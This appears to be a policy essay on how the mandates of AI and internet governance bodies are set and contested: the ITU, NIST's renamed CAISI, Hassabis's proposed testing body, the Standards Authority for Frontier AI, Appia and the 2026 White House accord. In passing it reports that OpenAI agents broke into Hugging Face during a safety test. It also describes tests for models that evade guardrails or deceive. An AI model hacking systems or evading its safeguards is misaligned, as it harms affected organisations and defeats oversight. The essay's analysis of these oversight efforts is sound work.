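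Some governments already use broader language. *بمشاركة سوريا.. الاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات يقر خططه الاستراتيجية والمالية حتى 2030* (2026), from Syria's state news agency SANA, reports that the conference adopted resolutions on cooperation in AI governance. The article is weak evidence of what the resolutions say, because it also claims that delegations from all 194 members attended. It does show that a limited instruction can be presented to a national audience as a broader one.

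Russia failed to win a seat on the ITU Council, which oversees the union between conferences, according to UNN's *Russia did not receive seats in the governing bodies*. Ukraine's foreign minister attributed this to the war and Russia's attacks on communications systems, so the result is weak evidence of whether governments like Russia's ideas for the internet. The loss still leaves Russia, one of the most persistent advocates of a larger ITU role, without a vote on the Council.

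### The argument over a larger ITU

The Internet Society mainly objects that governments would take over work that others already do well. The IETF is open to anyone, whereas companies, engineers and civil society groups attend the ITU as observers, with no vote and limited speaking time. The Internet Society fears that central control over routing and addresses would split the internet into networks that connect badly. It also expects compulsory fees for sending traffic to raise costs for small operators and harm users in developing countries. It does support ITU studies on AI that stay within the ITU's technical remit and avoid duplicating other bodies' work.

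The Internet Society supports the IETF and would lose influence if the work moved to the ITU in Geneva, but its point about votes is correct. A larger ITU would give more power to communications ministries, which may want things that their countries' engineers and internet users do not.

States that want a larger role appeal to equality. According to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in *中国代表团在国际电联2026年全权代表大会期间举行招待会* (2026), China's ambassador to Qatar said at a reception in Doha that every country should have an equal voice in shaping the digital future. A deputy minister added that China supports a central role for the UN in international affairs. Supporters can also cite the declaration from a 2005 UN summit in Tunis, in which governments called authority over internet-related public policy "the sovereign right of States". Open membership is less useful to a country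 that can't afford to send engineers to meetings, but at the ITU, Rwanda has the same vote as the United States.

The ITU gives states equal votes, but it is more useful to those that can send many experts. China has more than 150 member organisations there and sends nearly 1,000 experts a year to its meetings and events, by the ministry's own count. A country with two delegates has an equal vote at the plenipotentiary conference but can follow only a few of the technical committees that develop most standards.

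African governments have a more specific complaint. In January 2026, five of them, including Nigeria and South Africa, submitted a proposal to the ITU's working group on internet policy. The title listed by the ITU includes the phrase "addressing risks to Internet resources". The governments may well have been thinking of AFRINIC, the registry that hands out internet numbers in Africa, which a court in Mauritius put into receivership in 2023 after years of litigation. The existing system does not always work well, but repairing one registry does not obviously require a worldwide treaty.

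### A new name and new tasks at NIST

The US AI Safety Institute had no treaty or statute to protect it. The Commerce Department set it up at NIST in late 2023, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Its job was to develop safety standards and ways of testing advanced models, and it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Senators from both parties introduced a bill that year to give the institute a legal basis, but Congress did not pass it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

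In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* describes a shift from overall safety to making sure the United States dominates AI standards.

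The change was somewhat smaller than the new name suggests. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and was to evaluate models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also gave it new tasks. It would look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, assess how the United States was doing in international competition, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The same centre therefore has to measure how dangerous American models are and argue abroad for regulating them less, which gives EU regulators a reason to doubt its results, even if they are sound.

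### Which risks the framework may name

A month later, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration's stated reason was that AI should protect free speech and pursue objective truth without "social engineering agendas". In its view, the framework already went beyond technical matters, and removing these references would make it technical again.

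Critics can reply that a risk still exists even if a guide omits it. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists information integrity and environmental impacts among 12 risks. NIST can help answer factual questions such as whether a data centre uses a lot of electricity or a chatbot invents a doctor's credentials. The administration's complaint is more plausible for misinformation than for electricity, since somebody has to decide which statements are false, and governments have abused that power. But the instruction removes whole subjects, including parts that engineers could measure without making that decision, so this scope limit is itself a political choice about which harms matter.

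NIST had invited comments before it published the framework in 2023, and received about 400 sets from more than 240 organisations. The White House had also invited comments on its plan, and received more than 10,000. Consultation gave commenters a chance to influence the text, but no veto and no say over whether a later administration would keep it.

Congress had protected part of the framework. The law that required NIST to write it, which took effect in January 2021, calls for common definitions for several aspects of trustworthy AI, including privacy, fairness and bias. An administration can tell NIST to treat bias differently, but it could not drop the subject altogether without Congress. The law does not mention misinformation or climate change, so it did not protect those subjects.

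Changing a technical body's mandate can also affect people who were not consulted. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow the "most recent version" of NIST's supplement on generative AI. If NIST dropped a risk from the supplement, companies could qualify for the defence without considering that risk, even though the Texas legislature had not amended the law. The legislature did, however, choose to tie the defence to the most recent version.

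### Directors and the June 2026 order

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

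There are decent reasons not to let a recent employee of a developer test its models. But those reasons would apply to former employees of every developer, and to many of the people who know how to do the testing. If the Post is right that the problem was Anthropic in particular, companies may suspect that their relations with the White House affect more than appointments.

On 2 June, between Fall's arrival and departure, President Trump signed an executive order that moved part of CAISI's subject area to other agencies. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking ability (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" after consulting NIST and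 others (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

The order did not abolish CAISI's role, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's evaluations. But an intelligence agency now decides whether a model counts as covered, which is the decision that matters most to a developer. The order displaced CAISI from this work, and the president who issued it also controls CAISI.

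The administration bases its case on security. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists stronger cyber defences and the protection of American technology from foreign adversaries among the order's aims. Secrecy is useful here because a detailed public account of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers as well as defenders. Keeping the scheme voluntary also addresses the concerns of companies that feared a licensing system.

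Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the order would have "mandatory implications" despite its voluntary form. A bank or a power company might hesitate to buy a model that had skipped the government's review, and a developer might not want to be the only one that declined. The government also has other powers it could use, such as the export licensing that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

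The sharpest criticism of the secrecy came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. CAISI's record gives that argument some support. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than leading American models and easier to hijack, and customers could use those findings only because they were public.

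### Whose consent a change needs

An objector's position depends on which document the mandate is in.

| What changes | Who has to agree | What someone who objects can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ITU's constitution | Two-thirds of the accredited delegations at a plenipotentiary conference | A state can decline to ratify the change |
| The ITU's telecommunications treaty | A majority of delegations, if consensus fails | A state can refuse to sign and stay under the older text |
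| The ITU's work programme on AI | Member states, usually by consensus | A state can hold out for narrower wording |
| CAISI's tasks | The administration | Developers can withhold their models, and Congress can legislate |
| The subjects that the law requires in NIST's risk framework | Congress, normally with the president's signature | A citizen or company can lobby Congress |

The need for agreement at the ITU has made a sudden takeover of the internet very difficult. It has been much less effective at preventing gradual growth in the ITU's mandate, because a government that would never sign a treaty on AI may still accept a resolution about helping poor countries use it. The need for agreement also means the ITU can take years to make a change that most members want, even a good one. The Dubai vote showed that consensus is partly a habit, which a majority can abandon when the rules allow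 a vote.

CAISI could take on new work as fast as officials in Washington wanted, which is an advantage when models change every few months, but each administration can undo the last one's work just as fast. Developers are the only outsiders who can resist immediately, by refusing access, and they are more likely to do so to oppose a demanding test than to support people worried about misinformation or climate change.

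ICANN's rule for amending its mission is stricter than either, and it helped keep content commitments out of ICANN's new contracts. But such a rule would make it just as hard to correct a mandate that founders drew too narrowly, and a body that tests AI models would probably need such corrections more often than one that keeps a directory.

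## The frontier AI standards bodies proposed in 2026

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis published the best-known plan for a body that tests AI models. Under the plan, the body could make many of the changes to its mandate itself. By the end of September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were turning the plan into a private authority with no government supervisor, and six companies had signed a separate safety accord with the White House.

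### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wants the United States to create a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. It would write tests for hacking, biological threats and "other high-risk domains". It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to run the tests that bear on national security. Other tests would check whether a model working on its own tries to get around its safety guardrails or shows signs of deception.

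AI companies would provide most of the money, since the body would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power. In his essay, Hassabis proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described an independent majority, including winners of computer science's Turing Award, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. Neither list includes the public-interest groups and allied governments that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wanted.

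An independent majority might not be enough to offset the industry's money. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects complaints that FINRA is soft on the firms that fund it. A body can be soft while staying well within its mandate if it doesn't use the powers it has. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", a consulting firm found that it had labelled none in the first year, although public records suggested at least 13 candidates. The consultants advise lawyers who bring securities cases, so they aren't quite neutral.

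Review before release would be voluntary until the tests had proved "effective and robust", and then compulsory for any frontier model deployed in the US market. Developers would also work with the body on critical weaknesses that appeared after release. Hassabis does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, or what law would create the requirement. Yoshua Bengio, who directs research at the safety organisation LawZero, asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one. A roadmap would also help people who worry about scope, by letting Congress decide what the body may rule on before its approval became compulsory.

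### The benchmarks that decide who is covered

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would face review, and the body would encourage it to adopt other practices, such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details of its models. The exemption for start-ups and universities depends on the model's score, so a start-up whose model scored high enough would lose it.

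Because AI improves so quickly, the body's reach could expand even if its threshold stayed the same. Suppose three companies have models above the threshold in January. As methods spread, fifteen might have them by December, though nobody had decided to cover the other twelve. To cover only the leaders, the body would have to keep raising the threshold.

Hassabis wants regular updates that keep pace with AI's abilities, which suggests that he means the body to cover only the leading companies. That would spare smaller companies the cost of review. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better model comes out. A fixed level of danger would be a more sensible threshold for biological weapons, and the body would then cover more models every year.

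The closest precedent is ICANN's definition of DNS abuse, which can also grow without a change to the bylaws. The companies that bear the cost of that definition all wanted it short, but AI developers would disagree about where to set a threshold. A developer just below the threshold would want it raised, while one far above it might be glad to have a competitor go through the same review.

Supervision by the SEC, which oversees FINRA, could have slowed such changes, but only if the SEC treated a new benchmark as a new rule. Hassabis would like the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, so the body would have had a strong reason to call each update an interpretation of an existing rule, which FINRA can put into effect at once.

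### Watermarks and readable reasoning

Hassabis also wants the assessments to "ensure best practices", such as having models produce their reasoning in words that people can read and having AI-generated images carry a digital watermark, a signal that identifies them as machine-made.

Readable reasoning fits the rest of the plan, because a tester who can follow a model's reasoning is more likely to notice deception. Watermarking is worthwhile because it helps the public recognise artificial pictures, but it has little to do with whether a model can break into a power company. Hassabis makes watermarking part of the assessment but would only encourage staff vetting. Once the assessment became compulsory, a model might pass every test on hacking and pathogens but fail because its pictures had no watermark.

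The rule would also miss many of the images that worry people. A small image generator can produce convincing fakes while scoring far below the frontier, and Hassabis would exempt it. A general provenance law like California's can cover small generators too, so it seems a better place for such a rule.

Watermarking most resembles ICANN's content commitments, which also tied an aim outside the body's main purpose to an approval that companies needed. A watermarking requirement is much milder because it does not restrict what a picture may show. ICANN accepted its commitments some 15 years after its founding, under pressure from governments, while Hassabis would include watermarking from the start. Nobody could then call it mission creep, but a group with another worthy aim could later point out that the founders had already looked beyond dangerous capabilities.

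### Passing as a condition of sale

If passing its tests were required, the body would be close to a licensing office, because it would also choose which harms to test for and set the pass mark.

Codex went through a similar change in 1995, when a trade agreement gave its food standards legal weight, but it had been writing standards for three decades by then. AI developers would help write the first tests knowing that those tests might soon decide what they could sell, so fights over the tests would probably begin sooner. A country can also depart from a Codex standard if it has a risk assessment to justify its own rule, but Hassabis describes no way for a developer to show that its model is safe other than passing the tests.

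The United States may already have an informal condition of this kind. After the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Axios reports that OpenAI released the model to the public after negotiations and testing with the department. The June executive order made early government access voluntary, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for it in their release plans.

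In August the leading developers agreed with the White House on a framework for these reviews. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticizes Republican administrations, but its charge is hard to rebut because outsiders cannot see what limits the framework sets.

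The best argument for Hassabis's plan is probably that a body with a board and a public charter would give developers something to appeal to, which Anthropic lacked in June. TechCentral reports that critics think Washington might keep control and gain a smoother way to exercise it.

The requirement would also constrain some developers more than others. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how a US body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit their models. Kahn adds that a government building a model for its own military would not care about losing American customers.

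### The power to coordinate a slowdown

Hassabis says the framework "could be ratcheted up if the seriousness of the situation demands", and gives a coordinated slowdown in development as an example. He does not say who would decide whether the situation was serious enough.

Test results could inform that decision. If every new model helped novices to make a pathogen, the case for slowing down would be strong. But someone would have to weigh that danger against delayed medicines, lost income and the chance that a foreign developer would use the time to catch up, and experts in testing have no special authority on those questions. A slowdown would also extend the body's work from testing finished models before release to restricting research on models that nobody has built yet.

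The closest earlier case is the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, where an industry body also settled a commercial matter for all its members. The commissions enriched members at their customers' expense. A slowdown, by contrast, would probably cost developers money, at least at first, though it could also help the leading developers keep their lead. The exchange also had immunity from antitrust law, which an AI body might lack.

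Hassabis's phrase "technically focused" fairly describes how the body would work. Scientists would run experiments, replace outdated tests and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. But he never lists anything the body may not decide. He comes closest at the end of the essay, where he says that questions about new economic models, values and meaning should not be left to technologists alone, but there he is writing about the world after the technical problems are solved. His plan has the standards body decide how much danger to accept in the meantime, which is also a question of values.

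### From a federal plan to a private authority

The heads of Microsoft and Block quickly endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, with the SEC as supervisor.

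The SEC would have been an awkward choice to oversee the AI body. Kahn explains that the SEC has explicit authority over self-regulatory organisations, but that FINRA may not regulate matters unrelated to the purposes of the securities law. Testing for biological weapons has very little to do with fair securities trading. If the AI body had depended on the same statute, it would probably have needed an act of Congress, not just a presidential order.

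The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan writes that it failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. The two accounts draw on the same reporting and may both be right, since officials who disliked the order could have found that opposition useful. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

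OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four functions:

- supporting outside testers who examine models before release
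- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

This is a narrower job than the one Hassabis described, but the companies have also removed the government supervisor.

| | Hassabis's plan | The Standards Authority, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
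| Supervision | Federal | None |
| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies and laboratories where national security is involved | Undecided |
| A model that fails | Eventually barred from the US market | No enforcement powers announced |
| Models covered | All those above the body's benchmarks | Also set by the body's benchmarks, but probably without Meta at first |
| Watermarking | Part of the assessment | Not among the reported functions |
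| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not among the reported functions |

As of 5 December 2026 there was no public report that the authority had launched, though the companies' target ran into early 2027.

The choice of leaders may affect the body's scope as much as its list of functions does. People under discussion for the senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. A purely technical committee would be unlikely to need a former secretary of state as its leader, so the companies presumably expect some of the work to be political.

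### What the founders have not settled

The working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. If it did, it would do the same work as the auditors it certified and might be tempted to set rules that suited its own laboratory. ISO and IEC avoid a similar conflict by forbidding their committees to help run the registration service when a standard needs a registrar. An authority that left testing to others would also avoid the conflict, but it would depend on the quality of testers it did not control.

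The private authority's scope depends partly on CAISI, the federal centre that already tests some frontier models. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for its growing workload, and want to add tests to those it already runs. Nobody has settled how the two institutions would divide the work. OpenAI has supported both. Its June blueprint for federal policy called for a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If CAISI stays short of money and directors, the private authority could end up with most of the testing without anybody deciding that it should.

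Coverage is the most contentious open question. 李 reports that the founders do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though the standards could later apply to their models if those became capable enough. This fits badly with Hassabis's own warning to Axios that within 18 months open models might have much more dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond any government's control.

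Early exemption also has a drawback for the exempt companies, which would avoid the cost of review but might have no say in tests they later had to pass. Some people in the industry already fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. The founders have not announced membership rules, which would show whether the authority will be multistakeholder. If three developers only chose an advisory board, they would still hold all the power.

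For now, a company that thought the authority had exceeded its mandate could complain to the founders, refuse to take part, or bring an antitrust case.

### What Zuckerberg and Huang object to

李 reports only that both men questioned new AI regulation. Huang's published remarks from September are about the warnings behind the plan, not the body. He told a conference in Los Angeles that predictions of human extinction were "not grounded on science" and that making them was irresponsible.

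If Huang is right about extinction, a body designed to prevent it would be acting on speculation, and calling its work technical would give that speculation more authority than it deserves. But a committee could test models for hacking without taking a position on extinction. During a safety test this year, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and a committee could measure how easily the next model would do the same.

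Both men also have commercial reasons for concern. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, and Meta would face standards written by three of its rivals. These interests do not make their objections wrong, and the founders of the authority have commercial interests too.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers that protect them from competition, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson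 said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a small group of companies writing them "behind an antitrust waiver". He has also accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel.

Others doubted that the companies needed a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one if the three companies only wanted to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities had already said competitors may share information on cybersecurity. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. The 2004 law that limits damages against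 standards bodies may be one such route, if the three developers open their authority to other interests.

An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier than a discussion of tests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This would go further than allowing certain conversations, and the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors.

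Antitrust law currently limits the least technical part of Hassabis's plan, the slowdown, although the plan itself sets no such limit. Ferguson's argument concerns only competition, and he did not say whether a slowdown would make anyone safer. If it would, antitrust law would be blocking something valuable. Congress could resolve this by authorising a slowdown under public supervision, which would also take the decision away from the companies.

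### The Appia Foundation

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a supporter of open-source projects. Appia's task is more modest. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it will write open specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that third-party assessors can check. The specifications would come in modules, so that a hospital buying an AI system could reuse the evidence that the model's developer had already produced.

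As OpenAI describes it, Appia has none of the four features that make Hassabis's plan broad. Its criteria would apply only to those who chose to use them, and it has no power to keep a model off the market or to slow anyone down. Appia resembles C2PA in this way, since C2PA writes a specification for digital content and leaves others to decide the consequences. But an assessor usually has to say whether a company has met a requirement, whereas C2PA can describe a picture's history without judging the picture.

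This makes Appia's translation work harder than it sounds. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, leaves each company to set its own threshold for data quality. Appia could write a specification requiring assessors to record that threshold and check that the company followed it. It could also set its own threshold, which would make results easier to compare. Appia would then be making the judgement itself, and a customer or government could later make its threshold compulsory.

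OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations shows what a safer specification might contain. OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. Two governments could require all of these disclosures and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

### The White House accord

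On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
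2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Zuckerberg and Huang both supported it. Zuckerberg called it a start, and Huang said that innovation and safety do not conflict. Their support is consistent with their earlier opposition, because each company remains in charge of its own controls and chooses its own auditor. The accord creates no common auditor or test.

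The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could become a de facto standards body with no charter, no published membership rules, no scope limit and no seats for anyone outside the companies and the government. When the companies met officials on 3 December, they discussed the accord's timetable and joined in a public assurance about cryptography. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the shared view that the weaknesses AI companies had recently found posed no immediate and widespread threat. The accord is about controls inside companies, yet within ten weeks its signatories were using their meetings to reassure the public about something else, though cryptography is close enough to cybersecurity that few people would object.

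The December meeting also set deadlines, which The Standard lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

On that timetable, an auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Each company could write its own standards, but six different sets would be hard to compare, and customers or officials might soon ask for a common set. Appia's specifications could eventually meet that need, and so could the Standards Authority, since it plans to certify auditors. If the six companies adopted the authority's rules, Meta would be following standards written by three competitors, even though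 the authority did not expect to cover Meta at first.
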